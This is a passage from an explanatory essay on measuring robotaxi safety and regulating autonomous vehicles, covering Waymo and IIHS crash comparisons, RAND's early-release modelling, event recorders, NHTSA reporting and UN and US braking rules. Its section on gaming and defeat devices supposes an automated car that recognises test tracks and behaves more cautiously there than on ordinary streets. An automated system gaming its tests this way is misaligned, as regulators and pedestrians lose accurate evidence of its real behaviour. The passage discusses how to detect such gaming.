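They also adjusted for location, because robotaxis spend much of their time in dense districts, where everyone crashes more. Suppose human drivers have six crashes per million miles downtown and two in the suburbs, and do a fifth of their driving downtown, so they average 2.8. If a robotaxi company does 70 per cent of its driving downtown, human drivers with the same mix of driving would average 4.8. A robotaxi with two crashes per million miles would have 58 per cent fewer crashes than those drivers, but only 29 per cent fewer than the unadjusted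 human average.

A fair comparison also has to use the same unit. Most crashes involve more than one vehicle, so the US rate in 2022 was 1.9 crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A robotaxi company counts each of its own cars that crashes, which matches the second figure. Comparing its count with the first makes the robotaxis' crash rate look about 1.8 times as high, relative to the national rate, as it is.

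Waymo gives 95 per cent confidence intervals for its results, treating crashes as random events like the deaths above. By the same kind of calculation, 182 injury crashes imply a reduction of 79 to 85 per cent, and three serious crashes imply a reduction of 85 to 99 per cent. Both ranges assume that the benchmark is exactly right, which it is not. Without the allowance for unreported crashes, for example, the 82 per cent reduction becomes about 74 per cent. Waymo acknowledges that the reporting rate may differ between cities, and that it cannot adjust for time of day because the mileage data are annual averages.

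None of these errors seems large enough to erase the gap. There were also 93 per cent fewer injury crashes with pedestrians, 86 per cent fewer with cyclists and 82 per cent fewer with motorcyclists. These broad figures show no sign that risk has shifted from passengers to pedestrians, though they do not separate children from adults.

The mix of crashes has changed as well. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, against 404 expected, and 88 front-to-rear crashes, against 169 expected. Front-to-rear crashes now make up almost half of the total. It is easier to teach a car not to hit other vehicles than to keep other vehicles from hitting it. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviewed 78 Waymo crashes from August 2025 to March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag, and found that many involved serious mistakes by other drivers.

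### What outside researchers found

The main safety figures come from Waymo, the company with the most to gain from them. Understanding AI's *Very few of Waymo’s most serious crashes were Waymo’s fault* advises scepticism about company research, but reports that Waymo has published its methods in peer-reviewed journals, that anyone can download its data, and that outside experts have called the method credible.

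The IIHS study is a better check because its researchers accounted for unreported crashes by lowering the robotaxi figure instead of raising the human one. They read company reports to NHTSA from 2021 to 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police, ignoring damage to expensive sensors. Of 736 crashes on public roads with the automated system driving, only 159 met that standard, including the "maybes". Sixty-four of those involved a driverless Waymo.

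On this measure, Waymo's crash rate was 68 per cent lower than human drivers' in the same areas (confidence interval 60 to 75 per cent). Its rate of non-fatal injury crashes was 81 per cent lower, almost the same as Waymo's own figure.

The two estimates agree closely even though their benchmarks differ widely. In San Francisco, Waymo puts the human rate at 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues at the IIHS put it at 1.27. The IIHS figure covers a wider urban area, is not weighted towards the streets robotaxis use and does not adjust for unreported crashes. Waymo's estimated reduction in injury crashes in the city is 90 per cent by its own method and 76 per cent by the institute's. The institute's estimate for crashes of all severities is 35 per cent. Its benchmark probably understates the danger of the streets where Waymo drives most, but a fivefold gap between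 benchmarks is a good reason to distrust any single precise percentage.

The institute's sample was also too small to support firm conclusions about particular groups. It included three crashes with cyclists, a rate 1.19 times that of human drivers, with an interval from 0.38 to 3.69. Waymo's later data provide much stronger evidence on that question, but the results depend on Waymo's method.

Some of the safety comes from cars having nobody on board. About half of the Waymos in the 64 crashes were empty, and 81 per cent of the crashes involving empty cars caused only property damage, compared with 55 per cent when someone was inside. Teoh and colleagues call this a statistical bias that may also be a real benefit, unless robotaxis add traffic. Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and crashes that set off airbags fell by about as much as injury crashes.

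Insurance claims offer a third approach, since people have a financial reason to file them. The insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, compared claims over 25.3 million miles. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that Waymo had 88 per cent fewer property-damage claims and 92 per cent fewer bodily-injury claims than the driving population as a whole. Compared with people driving recent models, which have better safety equipment, the reductions were 86 and 90 per cent, so that equipment explains little of the difference.

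Nobody can do the same for Waymo's competitors, because federal rules require companies to report crashes but not miles. A crash count alone can mislead. Enrico (2026) reports in *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles* that Waymo's crashes in the city tripled as its fleet grew, while its crash rate per mile fell. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types, which allows it to cover every reporting company without mileage data, but it cannot show whether any company's cars crash more or less often than human drivers do. IIHS president David Harkey said in the institute's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that the federal data system "isn’t good enough to allow continuous monitoring of a large-scale expansion".

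### New roads and new software

A crash record shows how particular software performed on particular roads. Waymo's comparison leaves out freeways, where the company has since stopped carrying passengers. None of the five areas it covers gets much snow, unlike Denver, where Waymo opened in 2026. Teoh and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to Waymo's future locations or to other companies.

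Some evidence suggests that Waymo's safety record carries over between similar cities. The human benchmark for injury crashes varies from 1.95 per million miles in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco, but Waymo's rate stays between 0.52 and 0.86 in all five areas. Evidence on injuries also builds up quickly in a new place. If human drivers there had 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, one such crash in two million robotaxi miles would be enough to show that the robotaxis did better. Evidence on deaths would still take hundreds of millions of miles.

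Insurers have to set a price before that evidence arrives. Actuaries often use credibility weighting, averaging a customer's own record with a broader benchmark and giving the record more weight the more relevant it is. If an insurer gave Waymo's existing record a weight of 70 per cent in a new city and the human benchmark 30 per cent, it would expect 1.6 injury crashes per million miles there. That is less than half the human rate but more than twice Waymo's. Regulators could reason in the same way, although they would have to justify the weight.

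Software is harder to assess, because the published record combines all versions since the service began. Waymo drives roughly four million miles a week and, at its usual rate, has between two and three injury crashes in that time. If an update doubled that rate for a month, the cars would have about 21 injury crashes instead of 11, but the cumulative reduction would fall only from 82 to 81 per cent. Someone checking the monthly figures would probably notice the problem, which would not be apparent from the cumulative figure.

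Waymo says it combines versions because smaller samples are less conclusive, and notes that researchers group several manufacturers together when they study automatic emergency braking. Combining versions is reasonable for estimating the technology's overall effect. But a regulator deciding whether to allow the next version needs to know how safe that version is, and the past average helps only if the next version is similar to earlier ones. The police-reportable crash rate in the IIHS study fell from 1.75 per million miles in 2023 to 1.18 in 2024, but the 2023 rate is based on 16 crashes, and Waymo's mix of cities changed between the two years.

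### Safer than which driver?

Even a perfect measurement needs a standard to compare it with. The average human driver is the easiest to measure, since police records cover everyone. But the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Suppose they do 5 per cent of the driving and crash ten times as often as everyone else. If attentive drivers have a crash rate of 1, the average is 1.45. A car 20 per cent better than average has a rate of 1.16, which is still higher than an attentive driver's. A car with Waymo's 82 per cent reduction has a rate of 0.26, which is lower than both the average and the attentive driver's.

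A second standard is the careful and competent driver, which Britain chose in its Automated Vehicles Act of 2024. This standard is higher than the average driver, and regulators can apply it to a single incident by asking whether a careful person would have done the same thing. A robotaxi that drives past a stopped school bus fails that test even if its fleet has few crashes.

Safety is hard to measure. Waymo can't calculate a crash rate for sober, attentive drivers, because nobody records how many miles people drive in that state. Instead, it compares its software in simulated emergencies with a model of an unimpaired driver whose eyes are on the danger. Waymo also reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated them with its software in place of each driver in turn. The software avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who started them, and 82 per cent when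 it replaced the other driver. These results depend on how realistically the simulator represents the road and the other people, which is hard for outsiders to check.

A third standard, the positive balance of risk, comes from the German ethics commission of 2017 and requires total harm to be lower with the cars than without them. Whether the cars meet it depends on which trips they replace, as well as on their crash rate. A robotaxi that replaces a drunk driver prevents far more harm than one that replaces a careful taxi driver or a bus. Waymo says there are no public data good enough to compare its cars with taxi or ride-hailing drivers, so this part of the assessment is mostly guesswork. The cars can also meet this standard while shifting risk from some people to others, and the other two standards don't prevent that either.

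Companies use their own standard. Waymo says its crash statistics are not meant to establish what is safe enough. Before each release, it decides whether its cars are safe enough by asking whether its evidence shows an "absence of unreasonable risk". But this means the company itself judges how much risk to other people is reasonable.

Of these standards, the careful and competent driver seems best for judging behaviour, and the total balance of harm seems best for judging whether to expand a service. A regulator needs both, because a fleet can reduce deaths overall while repeatedly doing something no careful person would.

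### Release early or wait?

In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute, compared allowing people to buy AVs once they are 10 per cent safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75 or 90 per cent safer. They projected road deaths under each policy for many combinations of assumptions, such as how fast people adopt the cars and how fast the software improves. Early release saved more lives in nearly all of the short-term projections and in every long-term one, often by more than half a million.

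A simple version with invented numbers shows why. Suppose that human drivers would cause 40,000 deaths a year, and that AVs take over another 4 per cent of all driving each year after release. Their software starts out 10 per cent safer than people and improves steadily to 90 per cent safer over ten years, whether or not the AVs have been released.

| | Lives saved, years 1–10 | Lives saved, years 11–20 | Total |
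|---|---|---|---|
| Release at 10% safer | 58,000 | 223,000 | 281,000 |
| Wait until 90% safer | 0 | 79,000 | 79,000 |

Only about 1,100 of those lives come from the first two years, when the cars are barely better than human drivers. Most of the gain comes later, because drivers switch slowly and early release lets them start ten years sooner. If the cars spread twice as fast after a late release, waiting would save 158,000 lives, still far fewer than early release would.

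One objection to early release is that an early crash could destroy public trust. If regulators banned the cars for five years after the third year, early release would still save about 115,000 lives over the twenty years, more than waiting would. With a ten-year ban, it would save 43,000, fewer than waiting would. Teoh and colleagues write that the Uber and Cruise crashes reduced public confidence and ended those companies' programmes. So far, though, the damage has mostly been limited to the company responsible. Waymo drove about 39 million driverless miles in 2024, the year after the Cruise crash.

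Another objection is that the example assumes software steadily improves, while real updates sometimes introduce faults or fail to fix old ones, as Waymo's repeated freeway recalls showed. A bad update does more harm in a larger fleet. If AVs did a tenth of US driving at Waymo's injury rate, an update that doubled the rate would cause about 4,000 extra injury crashes a week. Early release therefore makes more sense when someone can detect a bad update within days and withdraw it.

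The people at risk in the early years are also different from the people who gain. With the invented figures above, a car 10 per cent safer than the average driver has a crash rate of 1.3. A drunk driver who switches to it becomes much safer, while a careful driver who switches takes on 30 per cent more risk. Koopman and Widen describe a similar shift of risk over time, in which pedestrians in the first few cities share the road with the least developed version. RAND's totals count everyone equally, so they do not show who gains and who bears the risk.

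RAND's early-release policy is also hard to carry out, because no regulator could confirm that a car is 10 per cent safer than a human driver. Cars with a death rate exactly 10 per cent below the human one would need to drive about 20 billion miles to show that the difference was more than luck, which would take roughly a century at Waymo's present pace. Larger improvements are much quicker to prove. Waymo uses the RAND study to argue against waiting for perfect technology, and its injury record is already more than 75 per cent better than that of human drivers, a threshold the study treated as demanding. When a company doesn't publish its mileage, outsiders cannot tell whether its cars are even 10 per cent safer.

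## How can regulators see the choices engineers have made?

Crash rates show how often a fleet hurts people, but they don't show which settings are responsible. A company whose cars brake late and hit pedestrians could have the same injury rate as one whose cars brake early and get hit from behind. Regulators need to be able to see the settings themselves to correct a bad one before someone dies.

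Cooper and Levy argue that hardly anyone outside the companies can see the choices engineers have made. Drawing on the scholars Deirdre Mulligan and Kenneth Bamberger, they warn that technical detail can hide choices of public importance. If a law requires only that a car be safe, somebody has to turn "safe" into a number of milliseconds or a probability. If only the manufacturer does this, its engineers in effect write the rule, and nobody else gets to argue about it.

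Cooper and colleagues propose a middle course between leaving the decisions to experts and giving policymakers too much low-level detail. They want computer scientists to build tools that express a system's uncertainty in terms policymakers can use without reading source code, and they want such risk assessments to be mandatory. Without this requirement, they fear, some manufacturers will deliberately build systems that are hard to assess, and injured people will have to prove what went wrong.

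### Measuring disagreement inside the car

The tool that Cooper and Levy describe would measure how far a car's sensors disagreed, and for how long. Suppose one camera places a pedestrian at the kerb on the pavement, and another places the same person a metre into the road. If the software takes 0.4 seconds to resolve the disagreement, a car at 25 mph travels about 4.5 metres in that time.

Before approving a car, a regulator could use such numbers to write a standard for what the car must do when a disagreement persists, such as slowing down. After a crash, an investigator could use them to tell whether the car handled ordinary uncertainty badly or had a software bug or a broken part. Cooper and Levy think this would help NHTSA decide when a fault justifies a recall. It could also make suing cheaper for injured people, since they would need fewer expert witnesses. They cite Facebook's tools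 for finding and correcting disagreements among its computers as a precedent, though they accept that these tools would not transfer directly to cars.

Measuring how often sensors disagree would catch only some errors. If every sensor misses a pedestrian in a dark coat, there is no disagreement to record, and the measure would not have exposed the wrong forecasts in the Tempe crash. A regulator would therefore also want to know how often the car's forecasts were right. Engineers could check this fairly easily, because the car usually sees a pedestrian's actual path within seconds of forecasting it.

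### What a car can afford to record

These measurements all depend on records. In 2016 NHTSA said that AVs should record, at a minimum, everything relevant to a crash, so that investigators could reconstruct it. Cooper and Levy point out that recording uses computing power that the car also needs for driving, so the choice of what to record is a trade-off.

Recording may add little to the stopping distance. If it takes 5 per cent of the computer's capacity and everything else slows in proportion, a latency of 151 milliseconds becomes 159, which adds 16 centimetres to the stopping distance at 45 mph. A latency of 717 milliseconds becomes 755, which adds 76 centimetres.

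The burden of recording also depends on what the car records. A car with ten cameras, each taking 30 eight-megapixel images a second at 1.5 bytes per pixel, produces 3.6 gigabytes of raw images a second, or about 13 terabytes an hour. Compression shrinks them a great deal, but it needs computing too. The car could instead record only what its software concluded, which is the label, position, confidence score and forecast for each object. For 200 objects, recorded ten times a second at 100 bytes each, that is 0.2 megabytes a second, one 18,000th as much as the raw images. Cooper and Levy's constraint is therefore real for images but weak for the software's conclusions, which show the most about engineers' choices.

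Recording only a random sample of moments, an option Cooper and Levy mention, would also save capacity. A car that recorded one second in every hundred would give a good estimate of how often its sensors disagree, but it would probably have no record of the second before a particular crash. The sample would therefore suit a regulator studying ordinary driving, but crash investigators need a recorder that a crash triggers.

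### Recorders

Many cars already carry an event data recorder, which saves a few seconds of data, such as speed and braking, around a crash. The European rules for these recorders, published on EUR-Lex, don't require carmakers to add a sensor just to supply the data, so a company's choice of sensors limits what investigators can learn.

For AVs, a UN working group has designed a further recorder, the data storage system for automated driving. Doherty (2021), one of the group's chairs, says in *IWG on EDRs/DSSAD* that its aim was to establish the cause of a crash and the state of the system and the driver. TRL's *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval* lists events that the recorder timestamps, such as the system detecting a collision, starting an emergency manoeuvre or asking a person to take over. These records can show whether the software or a person was driving.

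It also saves more detailed data when something triggers it. In spring 2026 the drafters required camera images from seven seconds before the trigger to seven seconds after it, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), a page on a site that tracks vehicle regulations. That window would have covered the whole Tempe sequence, which began 5.6 seconds before impact.

An image would have shown the woman and her bicycle but not how the software classified them. To find a missed hazard, an investigator has to compare what was there with what the software detected. In February 2026 the European Commission, Germany, the Netherlands and the UK proposed changes to how the draft covers the recording of "detected objects", according to GlobalAutoRegs' *DSSAD* (2026).

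A recorder that starts only after a collision also fails to capture near misses, which are far more common and could reveal a bad setting earlier. GlobalAutoRegs' *WP.29 Regulatory Project* lists a November 2025 European Commission proposal for a trigger based on time to collision, the distance to an obstacle divided by the speed at which the car is closing on it. A car 12 metres from a pedestrian at 25 mph is about 1.1 seconds from a collision. A two-second trigger would record that event, along with many harmless ones in which the car was already braking for someone on a crossing. Whoever sets the trigger has to balance false alarms against missed events, as engineers do when they decide when the car should brake.

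### Crash reports to NHTSA

NHTSA's crash-reporting order produces the main public data on AV crashes. The agency amended the order in 2025, and in May 2026 it asked for approval to keep collecting the reports in a streamlined form. According to PolicyRisk's *NHTSA Wants More Data on Robotaxi Crashes* (2026), a company must report a crash within five days if its automated system was on shortly beforehand and the crash killed someone, sent someone to hospital, set off an airbag or involved a pedestrian or other vulnerable road user. For AVs, the five-day deadline also applies if a vehicle needs towing. Other reports are due by the middle of the following month.

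NHTSA expects about 9,600 reports a year from about 110 companies. Each report takes two hours and costs the company about $250, far less than a serious crash would. The agency publishes the data every month, leaving out personal details and anything a company claims is confidential business information. It says it will review those claims and may release more later.

The reports cover outcomes. A company that raises its braking threshold does not have to report the change, so readers can only infer it from the crashes that follow. The reports also leave out dangerous behaviour that hurt nobody. Waymo's cars entered closed freeway lanes eleven times in the autumn of 2026 without a collision, so none of those entries required a five-day report.

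### Safety cases and AV STEP

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. HORIBA MIRA's *AV Safety and Security Abridged Report* (2023) proposed that companies submit one to the regulator. The company would describe the vehicles and how they operate, analyse the hazards, report the tests and explain how it manages safety. It would also have to argue that the evidence as a whole supports the claim that the vehicle is safe enough.

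For the figure at the kerb, a company might claim that its car rarely hits people who step out because it slows whenever the predicted chance of stepping out exceeds 2 per cent, and offer simulations and road data as evidence. A reviewer could then ask why the company chose 2 per cent, and whether people predicted to have a 2 per cent chance of stepping out do so one time in fifty. Crash reports alone would not prompt those questions. If Uber had needed a safety case in 2018, it would have had to show that its operators reliably caught what the software missed.

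Since 2020 the United States has had a voluntary standard for safety cases, UL 4600, which Koopman helped to write. It lists the topics a safety case should cover but sets no performance level for the car, so a company can follow it with almost any braking threshold it can defend. The company also chooses the claims and most of the evidence, and a well-organised argument can still rest on a bad assumption.

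In December 2024 NHTSA proposed AV STEP, a voluntary programme that would have given the agency evidence of engineers' choices. Companies that joined would have submitted to independent assessment and reported data from the road, and NHTSA would have published some of what it learned. As of March 2026 the agency had not put the programme into effect. Companies with the weakest evidence would have had the most reason to stay out, so the programme would probably have shown regulators the choices of the more careful ones.

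### The UN regulation

The UN forum on vehicle rules adopted the most ambitious instrument on June 24, 2026. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) describes the rules as the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems. The forum passed the same requirements under two treaties with different legal effects.

Under a 1958 treaty, a country that approves a vehicle approves it for the other members too. The United States, Canada and China don't belong to the treaty, as CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* explains. A July 30 notice from the United Nations (2026) gave members six months to object to the new Regulation No. 185. It fails only if more than a fifth of the 62 members object, which means at least 13. Those who took part in the June vote were unanimous, so the regulation will very probably take effect at the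 end of January 2027.

The version under a 1998 treaty has already been adopted. Twelve parties voted for it, including the United States, China and the EU, and three abstained, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). It binds no company until a government puts it into national law. Governments are expected to start that process, but a government that decides it can't adopt the rules only has to explain why in writing, according to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026). GlobalAutoRegs reports that on July 30 China published its own mandatory standard, which applies to new vehicle types from July 2027. The law firm Sidley, in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), thinks the United States almost certainly won't copy the UN text into its regulations.

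The UN rules combine several of the instruments above. Sidley's summary of the draft lists a safety case, audits of how the company manages safety, evidence that its simulations are credible, monitoring of cars in service, and the recorder. Companies must also define the roads, weather and speeds for which they designed the system. Regulators who adopt the rules will see far more than NHTSA does now.

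Regulators won't see comparable numbers, because the rules state goals without measurable limits. For example, the car must not cause a collision, and if it can't avoid one, it must try to make it less severe. It must also be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, the draft guidance leaves each manufacturer to explain how it interprets this standard and treats no approach as better than another. Two companies could therefore submit good safety cases for very different cars, and a regulator would have trouble telling which one gave pedestrians more protection.

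### One page for one setting

Companies could fill that gap with a short, standard disclosure for each important setting, listing the value in use, the range tested, and the effects on collisions, delay and different groups of people. The sketch below uses invented figures for one setting, the predicted chance that someone at the kerb will step out at which a car slows to 15 mph. A real disclosure would also list the software version and the streets, and mark which figures came from simulation.

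| Car slows when the predicted chance exceeds | 1% | 2% (in use) | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians hit, per 100 million miles | 8 | 10 | 16 |
| Rear-end crashes, per 100 million miles | 50 | 40 | 34 |
| Delay per ride | 20 s | 12 s | 6 s |
| Adults stepping out: car had already slowed | 96% | 94% | 88% |
| Children stepping out: car had already slowed | 90% | 85% | 72% |

Lowering the threshold from 2 to 1 per cent would spare two pedestrians for every 100 million miles, but it would also cause ten more rear-end crashes and add eight seconds to each ride. If each ride takes eight miles of driving, including the empty miles, passengers would lose about 28,000 hours in total. A legislator with no engineering training can have an opinion about that trade-off. Raising the threshold to 5 per cent would widen the gap between adults and children from 9 points to 16, which can be seen in the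 last two rows but not in the totals.

Nobody can judge 2 per cent on its own, so the alternatives matter as much as the value in use. The regulator should choose the range of settings to test, because a company could make its own setting look moderate by testing two extreme ones. The rows on adults and children would also have to include people whom the software never detected, since they are at greatest risk, and testers would need to mark them by hand in the recordings.

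The main weakness of a separate page for each setting is that settings interact. For the Uber car in Tempe, removing the one-second pause or braking harder after it would have helped little alone, but doing both might have stopped the car. Separate pages on the pause and the braking limits would have made each setting look unimportant. Companies would need to test some settings together, and engineers would have to tell regulators which ones.

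### Trade secrets and lawsuits

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents most of the US car industry, supported the UN rules but objected to many of their details. It told NHTSA that safety cases reveal design choices, test methods and the reasoning behind safety decisions. Regulators need to see this information, which conflicts with the industry's interest in keeping it private. The group asked NHTSA to demand only the minimum information necessary and to bind every reviewer to confidentiality.

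Confidential review is reasonable for a complete safety case, which may represent years of work, but it is much less necessary for the one-page version. A rival that learned of the 2 per cent threshold would gain almost nothing, because the number is meaningful only with the software that produces the probabilities. Another company's software might give the same person a probability of 0.5 or 6 per cent. For the same reason, regulators shouldn't compare thresholds between companies, though they could compare collisions, delays and differences between groups.

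The industry's worry about lawsuits is harder to answer. In American civil cases, the injured side can demand a company's internal documents. If a company tests a threshold of 1 per cent, finds that it would spare pedestrians and then keeps 2 per cent, the test becomes evidence against it, so some companies might prefer not to run the test. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation wants to stop courts from treating internal safety analyses as admissions. But that would take evidence away from injured people, whom Cooper and Levy want to help. One compromise is to make the tests compulsory, so that no company could avoid producing the evidence by skipping them.

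The group also says that no government yet has the expertise to assess safety cases in the depth the UN text expects, and that heavy paperwork could slow software improvements. The first point is probably right about most regulators, and is a good reason to start with a few settings. The second applies less to a page that a company could produce by rerunning the same simulations before each release.

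### Gaming and defeat devices

Companies will adjust their cars to whatever a regulator publishes. If the regulator published only a figure for needless braking, engineers could improve it by making the car less likely to brake at all, so the regulator has to publish failures to brake when necessary alongside it. Engineers may also tune the software to the scenes in the test without intending to cheat, so a regulator would need to keep some scenes secret and change them regularly.

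Carmakers have deliberately cheated regulators before. Cooper and Levy recall that in 2015 Volkswagen turned out to have used software that made its diesel cars look cleaner than they were. Twenty years earlier, regulators had found that turning on the air conditioning in some Cadillacs switched off their emissions control. Engineers call such tricks defeat devices, and Cooper and Levy expect that a hidden trade-off between accuracy and speed could offer a similar opportunity to cheat.

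An AV could cheat on tests more easily than a diesel car, because it usually knows where it is. It could slow down for everyone near a known test track and for fewer people elsewhere. This would also be hard to tell from good engineering, because a well-designed car may change its settings with its surroundings, as Cooper and Levy want. The best check is to compare how a car behaves in tests and on the road, using random samples of ordinary driving that the company can't choose. If a car slowed for 94 per cent of adults on the track but 80 per cent on similar streets, the gap would need an explanation, whether the cause was fraud or an unrealistic test.

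### Networks with no visible threshold

A car that runs on one large neural network may have no explicit figure, such as 2 per cent, for its maker to disclose. After a crash, investigators may not be able to identify any setting that caused it.

In a status update to the UN working group, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, Japan reported broad agreement that the new rules can apply to such networks and that these networks should not become a special case. Regulators and companies also agreed that it is important to explain a network's behaviour and find the root cause of a failure. Japan wants to study explanations further and then consider whether to amend Regulation No. 185.

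A tester can still measure a threshold from the outside, for example by simulating the dusk scene a hundred times and moving the person slightly closer to the road each time. If the car begins to slow when the person is 40 centimetres from the edge, that distance is in effect the threshold, even though no engineer chose it. Repeating the test with a child, or a person in a wheelchair, would show whether the distance changes. Tests like these could supply every row of the one-page disclosure, because each row describes what the car does.

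Testers can cover only some of the scenes a car might meet. Ten features, such as light, rain and clothing, with five values each, give nearly ten million combinations, and a network may behave oddly in one that testers skipped. Some models write out their reasoning before they drive, which may help an investigator form a theory, but the text doesn't necessarily describe what determined the car's path. A recording of what the car detected and did is better evidence.

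### Who acts on what they see

Cooper and Levy concede in a footnote, citing the computer scientist Joshua Kroll, that transparency is not enough for accountability. A disclosure changes nothing unless somebody reads it, has a standard to judge it by and can make the company respond. Publishing the figures could even help a company avoid blame, because after a crash the company could say it had disclosed the risk.

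The Cruise case shows why the power to suspend permits matters. A recorder would have made it easier to catch the company's false report, which left out that its car had dragged a pedestrian. But California stopped the driverless service by suspending Cruise's permits. If the state had only been able to publish the video, Cruise could have kept carrying passengers.

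## How can a trade-off be written into a rule?

California could suspend Cruise's permits, but no rule specified how sure the software had to be that nobody was under the car before driving on after a crash. To write one, officials would have to pick a number, and in doing so decide how to weigh harm to an injured person against a blocked lane. Drafters have already made such choices in rules for lane keeping and emergency braking.

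### Cutting in under UN Regulation 157

*UN Regulation No 157* (2021), from the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), was the first international rule for a system that does the driving. It covers automated lane keeping, in which the car steers, accelerates and brakes within one lane of a road closed to pedestrians and cyclists. Wagner, a researcher at the German Aerospace Centre, considers this essentially Level 3 automation, so a person must be ready to take over. The original version capped the speed at 60 km/h (37 mph), which in practice limited the system to traffic jams.

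The drafters had to decide what the car must do when another driver cuts in. No car can avoid every such crash, because someone can always swerve across a metre ahead. They therefore required the car to avoid the collision only if the time to collision, when the other car enters the lane, is longer than:

v / (2 × 6) + 0.35 seconds

Here v is the difference in speed between the two cars, 6 is the assumed braking in metres per second squared, and 0.35 is the assumed response time in seconds. Multiplying by v gives a distance, v²/12 + 0.35v, which is the ordinary stopping-distance formula applied to the speed difference. The other car counts as having entered once its front tyre is 30 centimetres past the lane marking, and its sideways movement must have been visible for at least 0.72 seconds by then.

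Suppose a car doing 40 km/h moves in front of the automated car, which is doing 60 km/h. The speed difference is 5.6 metres per second, so the limit is 0.81 seconds, or 4.5 metres. The automated car must avoid a collision if the other car enters five metres ahead, but not if it enters four metres ahead. At four metres, an automated car that responded and braked exactly as the formula assumes would hit the other car at a relative speed of only about 9 km/h.

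With a braking figure of 8 metres per second squared, the distance would have been 3.9 metres, and manufacturers would have had to prevent more crashes. On a wet road where the car can brake at only 4 metres per second squared, it needs 5.8 metres, so a company that wants to meet the limit in the rain has to make the car drive more slowly or leave more room.

The regulation also contains a model of a competent and careful human driver, which helps authorities judge which crashes a system should prevent. The model driver takes 0.4 seconds to recognise the danger, 0.75 seconds to start braking, then 0.6 seconds to reach full braking of 7.6 metres per second squared. In the example, this driver would need about 10 metres to avoid the crash. The automated car needs about 8.5 metres if the count starts when the sideways movement becomes visible. If both counts start at the same moment, the rule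 requires slightly more of the car than of an attentive person.

In September 2020, before UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 157* had taken effect, Germany proposed raising the regulation's speed cap to 130 km/h, according to GlobalAutoRegs. An amended text with the higher cap took effect in January 2023. It includes two models of the competent and careful driver, so even experts who agree on the principle can quantify it differently.

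### Emergency braking in ordinary cars

The US rule was written for cars with human drivers. Congress ordered it in 2021, and NHTSA adopted it in May 2024 as Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard (FMVSS) 127. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024) requires nearly all new cars, vans and pickups to brake by themselves when a crash is imminent. The standard has no exception for robotaxis, although its warning requirements assume a human driver and specify how loud the sound must be beside the driver's right ear.

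*Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*, a federal rule published online in the eCFR, requires the brakes to respond to vehicles ahead at speeds between 6 and 90 mph, and to pedestrians between 6 and 45 mph. In track tests, the car must avoid contact. It must stop behind a stationary car from up to 50 mph without help from the driver, and from up to 62 mph if the driver brakes too.

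About 77 per cent of the pedestrians killed in 2019 died in the dark, so NHTSA included night tests. The night tests take place at no more than 0.2 lux, roughly the light of a full moon, with low beams and again with high beams. In 2023 NHTSA tried the pedestrian tests on six recent vehicle models.

| Pedestrian test | Top speed | Cars that avoided contact at top speed |
|---|---|---|
| Adult crossing from the right, daylight | 37 mph | 6 of 6 |
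| Adult crossing from the right, dark, low beams | 37 mph | 4 of 6 |
| Child crossing from behind parked cars, daylight | 31 mph | 3 of 6 |
| Adult standing in the road, dark, low beams | 34 mph | 3 of 6 |
| Adult walking along the road ahead, daylight | 40 mph | 4 of 6 |
| Adult walking along the road ahead, dark, low beams | 40 mph | 1 of 6 |

One model avoided contact in every pedestrian test at every speed. NHTSA took the results as support for its view that most carmakers could comply by upgrading their software, with about 5 per cent of new cars needing an extra radar. The car industry disagreed. Alliance for Automotive Innovation's *Automakers Seek Repeal of Biden Department of Transportation's Flawed Automatic Emergency Braking* (2025) calls the no-contact requirement "practically impossible with available technology" and points out that only one tested vehicle met it. The group prefers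 the European standard, which lets a car reduce the severity of a crash that it cannot avoid. Among suppliers, ZF, Aptiv and Hyundai Mobis did not think the requirement was achievable. Luminar, which makes lidar, and Adasky, which makes thermal cameras, thought it was, though both would gain if carmakers had to buy more sensors.

The industry also warned of unsafe side effects, and a simple calculation gives this some support. To avoid hitting the mannequin, a car travelling at 37 mph and braking at 9 metres per second squared must start braking about 0.9 seconds before it would reach it. A mannequin moving at walking pace covers 1.3 metres in that time. If it would meet the middle of a car 1.8 metres wide, its centre is still about 40 centimetres outside the car's path when braking must start, and a real person might stop there. At 19 mph the car can wait until the mannequin is already in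 front of it. So at the higher test speeds, engineers have to make the car brake for what a person may be about to do, which brings false alarms.

FMVSS 127 includes only two tests for false alarms. The car drives over a steel plate of the kind that covers roadworks, and between two parked cars. In both tests, the system must not add 0.25 g (2.5 metres per second squared) or more to the driver's own braking. A car could pass both and still brake hard for plastic bags and steam. The rule therefore strictly limits missed hazards in a dozen or so scenes and leaves the false-alarm rate mostly to carmakers, whose customers will complain if it is high.

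### The delay to 2031

The standard was due to apply from September 1, 2029. According to *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026), NHTSA granted parts of the industry's petitions in November 2024 but left the rule largely unchanged. The Alliance sued in January 2025, three days before the change of administration, and the court put the case on hold the following month. It was still on hold in April 2026.

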